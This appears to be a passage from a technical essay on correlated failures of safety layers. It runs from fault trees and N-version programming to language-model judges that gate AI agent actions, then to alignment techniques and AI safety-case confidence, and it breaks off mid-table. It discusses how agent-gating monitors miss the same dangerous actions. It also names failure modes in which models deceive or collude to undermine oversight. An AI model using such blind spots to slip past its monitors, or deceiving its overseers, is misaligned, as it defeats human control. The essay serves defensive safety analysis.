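Vesely and colleagues suggest two improvements to the tank, and dependence affects them very differently. The first is to replace K2 with a pair of relays. If either relay can cut the power and their failures are independent, the pair's contribution falls from 30 per million to 0.0009, and the top event falls from 35 to 5. If nothing is known about dependence, the upper limit stays at 135, because whenever one relay sticks, the other might too. If a shared cause accounted for a tenth of each relay's failures and the other failures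 remained independent, the pair would contribute about 3 and the top event would be about 8.

The handbook concludes from the example that designers should put AND gates as near the top of the tree as possible, so that no single failure can cause the top event. This is good engineering, but it makes the calculation more sensitive to dependence. The upper limit under unknown dependence is about four times the estimate under independence for the original tank, and 27 times that estimate when two relays replace K2.

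The second improvement is to fit a pressure relief valve and remove the timer. Vesely and colleagues consider it a serious design error that the existing shutdown monitors the controls instead of the pressure. With the valve, overpressure could rupture the tank only if the valve failed too, so the contribution from overpressure could not exceed the valve's failure probability, no matter how the other failures depend on each other. If the valve failed on 20 demands per million (an invented figure), the top event's probability could not exceed 25 per million.

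### A classroom example

Nobody can check these ranges against real ruptures, because the tank is a teaching exercise. Its reservoir is infinitely large, and Vesely and colleagues say that they assume the component probabilities. The correlations in the two later analyses were chosen to demonstrate a method. The earlier reanalysis showed that the handbook's assumptions may underestimate the probability of failure, by up to a factor of about four. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues overstate this result when they write that it showed the assumptions do underestimate the probability.

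The handbook also simplifies the tree by leaving out wiring faults and nearly all "secondary failures", in which a component fails under conditions it was not built for. Heat, damp or a power surge could cause several components to fail this way at once, and the tree does not model that dependence.

Some shared causes would barely change the result for this system. If a surge welded every contact shut, K2 would stick too, and the tree already counts that rupture under K2. The result would approach the upper limit of 190.5 only if something disabled the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown on the same occasions while leaving K2 working. An engineer looking for shared causes could therefore start with what the pressure switch shares with the timer relay, K1 and the start switch, but not with K2.

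For this tank, an incomplete tree could cause a larger error than the wrong assumption about dependence. Vesely and colleagues report that students' most common mistake is to jump straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, and so miss K2. The students would then calculate a top event probability of about 5 per million instead of 35, too low by a factor of seven.

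## Do separately built safeguards fail separately?

Safeguards that do the same job in a similar way tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when their builders never communicated. The oldest evidence for this comes from ordinary software, and the newest from language models that check the actions of AI agents.

Two pumps can plausibly wear out independently, but software instead fails on inputs that its developers handled wrongly. For this reason, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to redundant software.

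### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that it stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so people are experimenting with the method again.

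By the mid-1980s, engineers used pairs of separately written programs in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. The expected gain in reliability depended on the two programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different set, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

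Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. This comparison would have missed a fault shared by all 28 programs, but detecting one would only have increased the number of joint failures.

The programs were very reliable: 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, including six that never failed. But on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

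They later published average failure rates of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. The vote fails when at least two programs fail together, and there are three possible pairs, so independent failures would give a rate of at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015. The actual rate was more than 20 times higher. The vote was still worth having, because it failed about one-seventeenth as often as a single program.

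### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of proper N-version programming. They argued that stricter development rules and more testing would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

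Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their best argument is that counting identical faults does not test independence. A vote fails when most of the programs fail on the same input, even if different faults cause the failures. In their experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not published failure rates for its six programs or tested statistically whether they failed independently, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's.

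A second experiment supported Knight and Leveson. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average failure rate was 0.006 for a single program and 0.0002 for a vote of three. The rate for the vote was roughly twice the highest that independent failures would allow. Both experiments found dependence, but its effect on the vote looks much smaller in the second.

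A better development method might still reduce joint failures, as the critics argued. Knight and Leveson replied that testing this would need a controlled experiment, which nobody had done. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) then studied the faults that caused the joint failures and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably not help much.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot settle whether separately built safeguards fail separately when their software is extremely reliable, because the predicted joint failures are too rare to test for.

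### How difficulty makes failures coincide

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that competent developers might write for a task. For a given input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of these programs that would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs separately and at random:

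1. On input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*). The choices are independent, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets, both fail with probability E[θ²], where E means the average.
3. The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]².

Rearranging the last line gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the product an analyst would get by assuming independence. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. The two programs fail independently on any single input, but not over many inputs, because the failure of one program suggests that the input was hard.

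For the chatbot, suppose that one harmful request in ten is hard and gets past a typical safeguard 41 per cent of the time, while the rest get past it 1 per cent of the time. On average, a safeguard misses 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5 per cent. The joint probability for two safeguards is

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0169

This is almost seven times the product, 0.0025, and the failure correlation is 0.30. Difficulty alone could therefore produce a correlation similar to the average Li measured.

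A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the joint probability only to E[θ³], or 0.0069, 55 times what independence would give, because nearly all the requests that get past two safeguards are hard ones, and the third misses 41 per cent of those. Each further safeguard would also miss about 41 per cent of the requests that reached it.

Knight and Leveson's averages imply that some inputs were much harder than others. When one program failed on an input, another randomly chosen program failed on it at least 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent for inputs in general. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, this means the standard deviation of θ was about five times its average. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar, which fits this result.

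The formula describes an average over pairs of programs, so a particular pair may do better or worse. θ depends on the developers as well as the input. If every developer learned the same mistake from a textbook, θ would be high for the inputs that the mistake affects.

### Two different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed in different ways. Let θ_A(*x*) be the difficulty of an input for programs developed by method A, and θ_B(*x*) its difficulty for method B. On input *x*, one program of each kind fails with probability θ_A(*x*) × θ_B(*x*). Averaging over the inputs gives

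P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose again that the filter and the monitor each miss 41 per cent of the tenth of requests that they find hard, and 1 per cent of the rest. Only the overlap between the two hard groups changes:

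| Which requests are hard | Filter misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth for both | 5% | 5% | 1.69% |
| A separate tenth for each | 5% | 5% | 0.09% |
| Independence | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

The joint miss rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of 19.

The model also supports mixing methods. Averaged over the inputs, θ_A × θ_B is at most the midpoint between θ_A² and θ_B². A developer with no reason to prefer either method therefore does at least as well with one program from each as with a random choice between two A programs and two B programs. But if method A is much better than method B, two A programs may be better than a mixed pair.

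### Gates for AI agents

An AI agent acts through software tools, so a bad decision can delete a database or publish a password. Many developers place gates between the agent and its tools to check each action before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether such gates fail independently.

The test used 1,119 written examples of agent actions: 560 that should be blocked, 379 that should be allowed and 180 that deserve a warning. One gate was a rule layer of 174 text patterns, with no language model. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Each gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges, because it often named the threat.

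A miss here means that a gate allowed one of the 560 dangerous actions or only warned about it. The table shows one pair of each kind:

| Pair | Misses of each gate | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 9 per cent of the dangerous actions that the rule layer had missed, about the same as its overall rate, but 49 per cent of those that Haiku had missed. An operator who added Opus behind Haiku and relied on that overall rate would expect it to stop about nine in ten of the dangerous actions Haiku missed, but it would stop only about half.

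Seven joint misses are too few to prove independence. The exact 95 per cent interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent, so the true rate could be almost twice the product. Yang also tried to show that the dependence between the rule layer and each judge was small enough to ignore, using limits set before collecting most of the judges' verdicts. None of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge passed the main test. All four passed a looser test, but so did a pair of judges that clearly failed together, so Yang discarded it.

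Combining the examples from three collections may also make the rule layer look more independent than it is. The layer missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in one collection but only about 6 per cent in the other two, whose examples its developers had used to improve the rules. When Yang compared actions only within each collection, the estimates for all four rule-and-judge pairs moved towards positive dependence, although none was statistically significant.

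On 558 risky code snippets from another research team, every gate missed most of the examples, and the rule layer's failures overlapped with the judges' much more. All these results come from fixed sets of actions, so they do not bound the joint failure rate against an adversary who adapts to the gates.

### Referring an action to a person

The figures above count an action as caught if a gate referred it to a person, which is reasonable only if someone is there to stop the action. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so calculated every result twice, once counting referrals as catches and once as misses.

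The choice of how to count referrals mattered most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the others referred between 2 and 17. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if referrals counted as catches, the lowest of any judge, and 9.8 per cent if they counted as misses. Five of the study's conclusions depended on the counting rule, and in each case counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5. Under that rule, for example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges counted as catching 21 more dangerous actions, but 8 of those were referrals.

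If reviewers approve a share *r* of the dangerous actions they receive, GPT-5.5 and the reviewers together miss 8 + 47*r* of the 560. At the chatbot reviewers' failure rate of about 5 per cent, the total missed would be about 10. A safety case that multiplies the 1.4 per cent figure by the reviewers' failure rate counts the reviewers twice, because 1.4 per cent is already the combined miss rate if they stop everything they receive.

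### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang expresses dependence as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent gates that would give the same joint miss rate. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the gates' separate miss rates, which for two gates is the square root of their product. Then

equivalent layers = ln P(all miss) / ln *g*

For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so the pair counts as ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Two independent gates would count as exactly 2 layers.

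Complete overlap gives 1 only if the gates have equal miss rates. Suppose one gate misses 50 per cent of dangerous actions and another misses 1 per cent, and the first gate misses everything the second does. The first gate adds nothing, but *g* is 0.071 and the formula gives 1.74 layers. Yang therefore reports a floor for each stack, which is the value the formula would give if every other gate also missed whatever the best gate misses. A result close to the floor means almost complete overlap, even if it is well above 1.

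The next table counts referrals as misses:

| Stack | Missed by every gate, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

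The four judges, three Claude judges and GPT-5.5, gave less protection together than two independent layers would have. More actions got past all four judges than got past the rule layer combined with any single judge. Of the 32 actions that all three Claude judges missed, GPT-5.5 blocked 13 and the rule layer blocked 28.

A gate's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the whole system's safety. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but every additional action it stopped was already stopped by at least one judge in any group of three. A developer who measured only the rule layer would have recorded a clear improvement in safety, even though the system as a whole was no safer.

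Independence alone isn't enough either, because a gate that misses half of all dangerous actions still lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent. In the collection where the rule layer missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions, pairing it with a judge was better than pairing two judges in only 1 of 12 comparisons. Yang recommends choosing gates that work in different ways and then measuring the whole stack.

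### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

If the Eckhardt–Lee model explained all the overlap between judges, two judges would fail independently among actions of equal difficulty. Nobody can observe θ directly, so Yang estimated an action's difficulty from the share of other gates that got it wrong, leaving out the two judges under study. The table shows how much of the excess joint failure, above what independence predicts, this score explained:

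| Gates used to score difficulty | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Adding the rule layer lowers the share because its misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. Neither score measures θ well. With two judges, the number who get an action wrong can only be zero, one or two, and actions with the same number can still differ a lot in difficulty.

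The unexplained overlap could therefore come from additional difficulty that the score is too coarse to detect, or from a weakness that language models share. Yang concludes that these data cannot determine how much comes from each, and that the unexplained overlap is not evidence of a common mechanism.

The joint miss rate is the same whatever the explanation. The distinction matters more when a developer is choosing another gate, and the Littlewood–Miller model is more useful for that choice than a single scale of difficulty. Many actions that were hard for the judges were easy for the rule layer, so the developer can look for a gate with different hard cases without first explaining why the judges share theirs.

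### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

In Yang's study, using judges from different companies added very little independence. A DeepSeek judge paired with any of the other four judges was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude judges. Paired with the rule layer, it was equivalent to 1.83 layers.

The overlap between judges was also more stable than their separate miss rates. The current version of Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. An older version missed only 21 dangerous actions but raised false alarms on 76 harmless ones. When the test was repeated with older versions, pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers.

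An operator might not know which version of a model is running. Yang requested one version of Opus, but for 50 of the 112 batches of examples the answers came from an older one, and usually the only sign of this was in the log of which model was used. A safety case can therefore rest on tests of a different model from the one it names.

Several other recent studies also found evidence of shared failures. Yang cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models from different companies both answer wrongly, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models are worse at overseeing other models whose errors they share. Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) measured seven layers of defence around a single chatbot model and found positive failure correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all 15 pairs they could measure. Difficulty accounted for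 nearly all of the association.

The title of a 2026 paper by Kohli, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, refers to the amount of independent information in a panel's votes. If every pair of *n* votes has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Yang's judges had a median failure correlation of 0.43 when referrals counted as misses. At that correlation, nine votes would be worth 2.03, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2.33.

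Li tested more directly whether using the same model twice makes errors coincide, in a two-stage system for classifying network attacks. The average error correlation was 0.298, but it varied widely between datasets. Across six open models, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.05 on denial-of-service attacks and from 0.15 to 0.78 on network probes. If two safeguards each failed 5 per cent of the time, they would fail together 0.3 per cent of the time at the average correlation for denial-of-service attacks and 3 per cent at the average for probes. Using 0.298 for both would overstate the first rate and understate the second.

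Li then compared three ways of pairing the stages:

| Pairing | Denial-of-service attacks | Network probes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at both stages | 0.013 | 0.513 |
| Different models | 0.028 | 0.509 |
| Same model, with the second stage's samples shuffled | −0.004 | 0.006 |

Changing the model had almost no effect on the correlation, while shuffling the samples removed it. Li therefore attributes the correlation to samples that are hard at both stages, whichever models are used. However, Li fine-tuned all six models on the same labelled data, which may have given them the same blind spots. The two stages also do different jobs, so the result may not apply to two safeguards that are meant to detect the same thing.

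An earlier version of Li's experiment gave an average correlation of 0.78. Li traced this to the labels. The second stage's correct answer was the first stage's answer under another name, so an error at one stage nearly always meant an error at the other. Bad labels could mislead a test of safeguards in a similar way. If 1 per cent of the requests labelled harmful were really harmless, two perfect safeguards would both let them through and appear to miss the same 1 per cent of harmful requests. The analyst should therefore check by hand that each joint failure is real before interpreting the results.

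### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Developers also hope to combine different techniques for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask which of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
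- **AI feedback** uses ratings from another model that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model under a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
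- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

They judge each technique against seven failure modes, defined as conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
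- **Deception:** models begin early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Evaluation:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

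In the next table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai's own table marks the technique as vulnerable:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
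| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The techniques in the first three rows are the cheapest to add to current training methods, but they share five failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one failure mode in the table. They also suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, whose cost may deter companies.

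The table's marks do not always match the text. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The table marks capability as unclear for Scientist AI, but the text calls it a failure mode. For representation engineering, the table and the detailed analysis both list dangerous generalisation as a weakness, but the later discussion says the technique is not prone to it. This last conflict affects the recommended combination of debate and representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the one failure mode they share.

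Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it contains no probabilities. A "yes" in the analysis covers any non-negligible chance of failure, whether 2 per cent or 90 per cent. A pair of techniques that shares five very unlikely failure modes could therefore be safer than a pair that shares one likely failure mode.

In principle, the Littlewood–Miller model could turn such a table into an estimate. An analyst would need the probability of each condition and each combination of conditions, and each technique's chance of failing under them. Running more test cases would not supply all of these numbers. Difficulty varies from one request to the next, but deception that emerges early in a model's training could affect everything the model does afterwards.

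Even one shared failure mode can make many techniques much more likely to fail together than they would be if they were independent. Dung and Mai note that ten independent techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failure, would all fail together with probability one in ten billion. If there were a one in 100 chance of a condition that defeated all ten, the joint probability would be at least one in 100.

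## How do AI safety cases combine their doubts?

A safety case rests on many claims, and its author is seldom certain of any of them. The author has to combine these doubts to decide how much confidence the main claim deserves, and dependence between them matters as much as it does in a fault tree. When the main claim needs every supporting claim to be true, one false claim defeats it. The doubts then combine as at an OR gate, where assuming independence usually overstates the total doubt. When several separate arguments support the same claim, the doubts combine as at an AND gate, because all the arguments have to fail before the claim loses its support. Assuming independence in this case can greatly understate the doubt.

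### Claims, side-claims and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries out Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems in general. The method builds a case from claims, evidence and side-claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. A side-claim states why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it.

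The example in the 2025 paper comes from a case that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that do not exist yet, so part of the case relies on noticing a new type quickly and withdrawing the system. The details are hypothetical:

- **Claim: the company detects a new type of attack and takes the AI offline within 7 days**
  - Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day.
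  - The company revises its safety case within 5 days of detection.
  - The company takes the AI offline within 1 day of the case's main claim becoming false.
  - Side-claim: these steps follow one another without delay.

Each of the first three claims has its own evidence and its own side-claim. For example, a successful drill supports the claim about taking the AI offline, and the side-claim is that the drill was realistic. A reviewer might object that staff would not follow the emergency protocol under pressure. Assurance 2.0 calls such an objection a defeater. Until somebody refutes it or accepts it as a residual doubt, every claim above it in the argument counts as unsupported. Reviewers therefore assess probabilities only after they have checked the logic and resolved the objections.

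Confidence in a claim is different from any failure probability stated in the claim. If a developer is 95 per cent confident that fewer than one harmful request in 5,000 ends in a harmful answer, the one in 5,000 limits how often the chatbot fails, and the 95 per cent measures how well the argument supports that limit. More testing can raise the confidence without making the chatbot any safer. A developer can also raise it by making a weaker claim. For example, Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all with the weaker claim that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability.

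An assessor's high confidence may also have little to do with the evidence. If an assessor was 90 per cent sure of a claim before the drill and 92 per cent sure afterwards, the drill added only two percentage points. In Assurance 2.0, assessors therefore consider the change in confidence as well as the final figure.

### Multiplying confidences or adding doubts

Assurance 2.0 offers two rules for combining claims that must all be true. Write W for the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ for the smaller claims, and "doubt" for 1 minus the confidence. The product rule is

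confidence in the claim = P(W) × P(S₁) × ... × P(Sₙ)

The sum of doubts is

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (doubt in W + doubt in S₁ + ... + doubt in Sₙ)

For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence gave confidences of 0.6 for the monitoring, 0.9 for the revision and 0.8 for taking the AI offline. Multiplying these gives 0.43, and including the four side-claims lowers the product to 0.2. The corresponding doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.7, and including the side-claims raises the total above 1, so summing the doubts gives a confidence of 0.

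| What the assessor assumes about the doubts | Confidence in the seven-day claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing (sum of doubts) | at least 0 |
| They are independent (product) | 0.2 |
| They overlap as much as possible | at most 0.6 |

One minus the sum of the doubts is the lower Fréchet bound on the probability that every claim is true, so the rule holds under any dependence between the claims. The 2025 paper, however, lists mutual independence among the rule's assumptions and states that the probability of at least one false claim equals the sum of the doubts when the doubts are independent. Two independent doubts of 0.1 actually give a probability of 0.19 that at least one claim is false. The probability reaches 0.2 only if the two claims are never false together. A developer who believed the paper would abandon the rule for claims that share a cause, even though it still holds for them.

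Barrett and colleagues point out that the three steps may share a budget, a team and research findings. Shared causes like these tend to make claims hold or fail together, which would put the true confidence between 0.2 and 0.6. The product would be too high only if the claims tended to fail on different occasions, for instance if the company could staff the monitoring properly only by taking people away from the revision work.

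Both rules can also be too pessimistic because they treat every smaller claim as necessary. If detection took two days and the revision took three, the monitoring claim would be false, but the company could still meet the seven-day limit.

For 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, the doubts about its seven components can total only 5 per cent. If the doubts are equal, each component needs 99.29 per cent confidence under the sum of doubts and 99.27 per cent under the product rule. The two rules almost agree when doubts are small, so assuming independence hardly affects the result here. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims.

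A whole safety case has so many components that each needs very high confidence. The six published cases examined in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) averaged 370 claims, pieces of evidence and defeaters in total. If 350 components all had to hold, and each had a confidence of 99.3 per cent, multiplying the confidences would give about 9 per cent overall. Adding the doubts instead would give a total above 100 per cent, leaving an overall confidence of zero. Reaching 95 per cent overall would take about 99.986 per cent in each component.

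### Two arguments for one claim

A second argument for the same claim can raise confidence in it. Engineers call each argument a leg. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the British defence standard 00-56 recommended arguments with two different legs but gave no guidance on how much confidence the second one adds.

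Suppose one leg of the chatbot's safety case rests on tests of the whole service, with a doubt of 0.05, and the other rests on a review of its design, with a doubt of 0.1. The claim loses its support only if both legs are unsound. If the doubts are independent, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and confidence rises from 95 to 99.5 per cent. If the review is unsound whenever the tests are, the doubt stays at 0.05 and the second leg adds nothing. If the two doubts have a correlation of 0.3, the combined doubt is about 0.025, so the second leg removes only about half of the original doubt.

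The legs of a safety argument can share a weakness even when different people build them. If the testers and the reviewers use the same definition of "harmful answer" and it omits a category of harm, both legs are unsound. Having several safeguards also doesn't mean having several legs, because one leg can cover them all. If a single leg covers three safeguards and its test set is unrepresentative, the figures for all three are wrong.

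If an author treats a second leg of evidence as another necessary claim, the product rule gives 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent, which is lower than the confidence from either leg alone. For such cases, Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate "confidence-building block", in which the author must argue that the two sources of evidence rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

Assurance 2.0 also has a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two pieces of evidence for a claim C:

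P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The second piece helps most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Suppose a first round of tests leaves an assessor 90 per cent confident, and a second round would succeed with probability 0.95 if the claim is true. The benefit depends on how easily the second round could succeed if the claim is false:

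| Chance that the second round succeeds although the claim is false | Confidence after both succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

In the last row the second round has the same blind spot as the first, so its success carries no information.

Evidence that looks favourable can lower confidence. Suppose a company is 90 per cent sure that its monitoring detects new attacks, and a year passes without an alert. If the chance of a year without alerts is 50 per cent when the monitoring works and 95 per cent when it doesn't, the company's confidence should fall to 83 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake for a safety case to present the quiet year as a supporting leg of its argument.

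Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give each structure its own rule. They use Subjective Logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual settings give

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

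Eighteen favourable observations and no unfavourable ones therefore give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If two sources each supply 18 favourable observations, the analyst must say whether their evidence overlaps. The rule for independent evidence pools the observations, which raises belief to 36/38, or about 0.95. The rule for dependent evidence averages them, so belief stays at 0.9. The framework has separate rules for combining claims when all of them must hold and when one is enough.

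Each reasoning step in this system has its own strength. In Herd and colleagues' worked example, each step has a belief of 0.95, so even perfect evidence at the bottom of the argument produces a belief of only 0.86 at the top.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that most of their rules need independent evidence, which real cases often lack, for example when several metrics come from one dataset or one AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of overlapping evidence to future work. Analysts can currently choose between pooling and averaging, but two test sets that share a third of their prompts fall between the cases those two methods suit.

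### Turning confidence into a failure probability

Someone who has to decide about a whole system may need one failure probability for each part of it, and "95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.001" is two numbers. Bishop and colleagues show how to combine them conservatively. If the claimed rate is *y* and the doubt is *x*, the assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand is at most

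x + y − xy

The formula uses the same worst-case prior as conservative Bayesian inference, in which the system always fails if the claim is false. With a doubt of 0.05 and a claimed failure rate of 0.001, the result is about 0.051. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, so claiming a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would only reduce it to 0.050.

Bishop and colleagues wanted to test a kind of reasoning they had met among engineers: "I am 99 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.00001, so I can safely treat it as 0.001." The formula gives 0.01001, about ten times the engineer's figure of 0.001. To justify 0.001, the engineer would have to be slightly over 99.9 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.00001, leaving a doubt of no more than 0.00099.

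The result is so severe because the formula uses only the bound on the failure rate and the confidence in that bound. If a system has handled 4,602 demands without failure, an assessor can be 99 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.001. The formula turns this into 0.011 because it does not use the record of failure-free demands. Bishop and colleagues say the method becomes less severe once the assessor adds extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

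A limit on how bad the system can be also helps. For the chatbot's claim of fewer than one harmful answer in 5,000 requests, 95 per cent confidence gives a worst case of about 0.05. But suppose the company is certain that the filter alone misses no more than 5 per cent of harmful requests. The whole system then cannot do worse than 0.05, whatever the dependence between its safeguards, and the worst case becomes

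0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0027

That is about one harmful request in 370.

Multiplying two of these worst-case figures can understate the probability that both safeguards fail, again because of estimate-level dependence. If there is 95 per cent confidence that each safeguard has a failure rate of 0.001, each gets a worst-case figure of 0.051, and the product is 0.0026. But if the only doubt is whether their shared test set was any good, both claims are false together, and the worst-case joint probability is 0.05, about 19 times the product.

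The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows what can happen when assessors don't state how confident they are in a safety claim. The main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the revised figure. Bishop and colleagues report that it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, how confident they needed to be, or what happened to the remaining doubt. Tests after licensing did support one in 1,000 with high confidence.

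### How much work is it?

Diemert and Weber estimated how long it would take to put numbers on a case of about 350 nodes. They compared a Bayesian network, a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, and their own method, Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief.

| Method | Decisions, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, average case |
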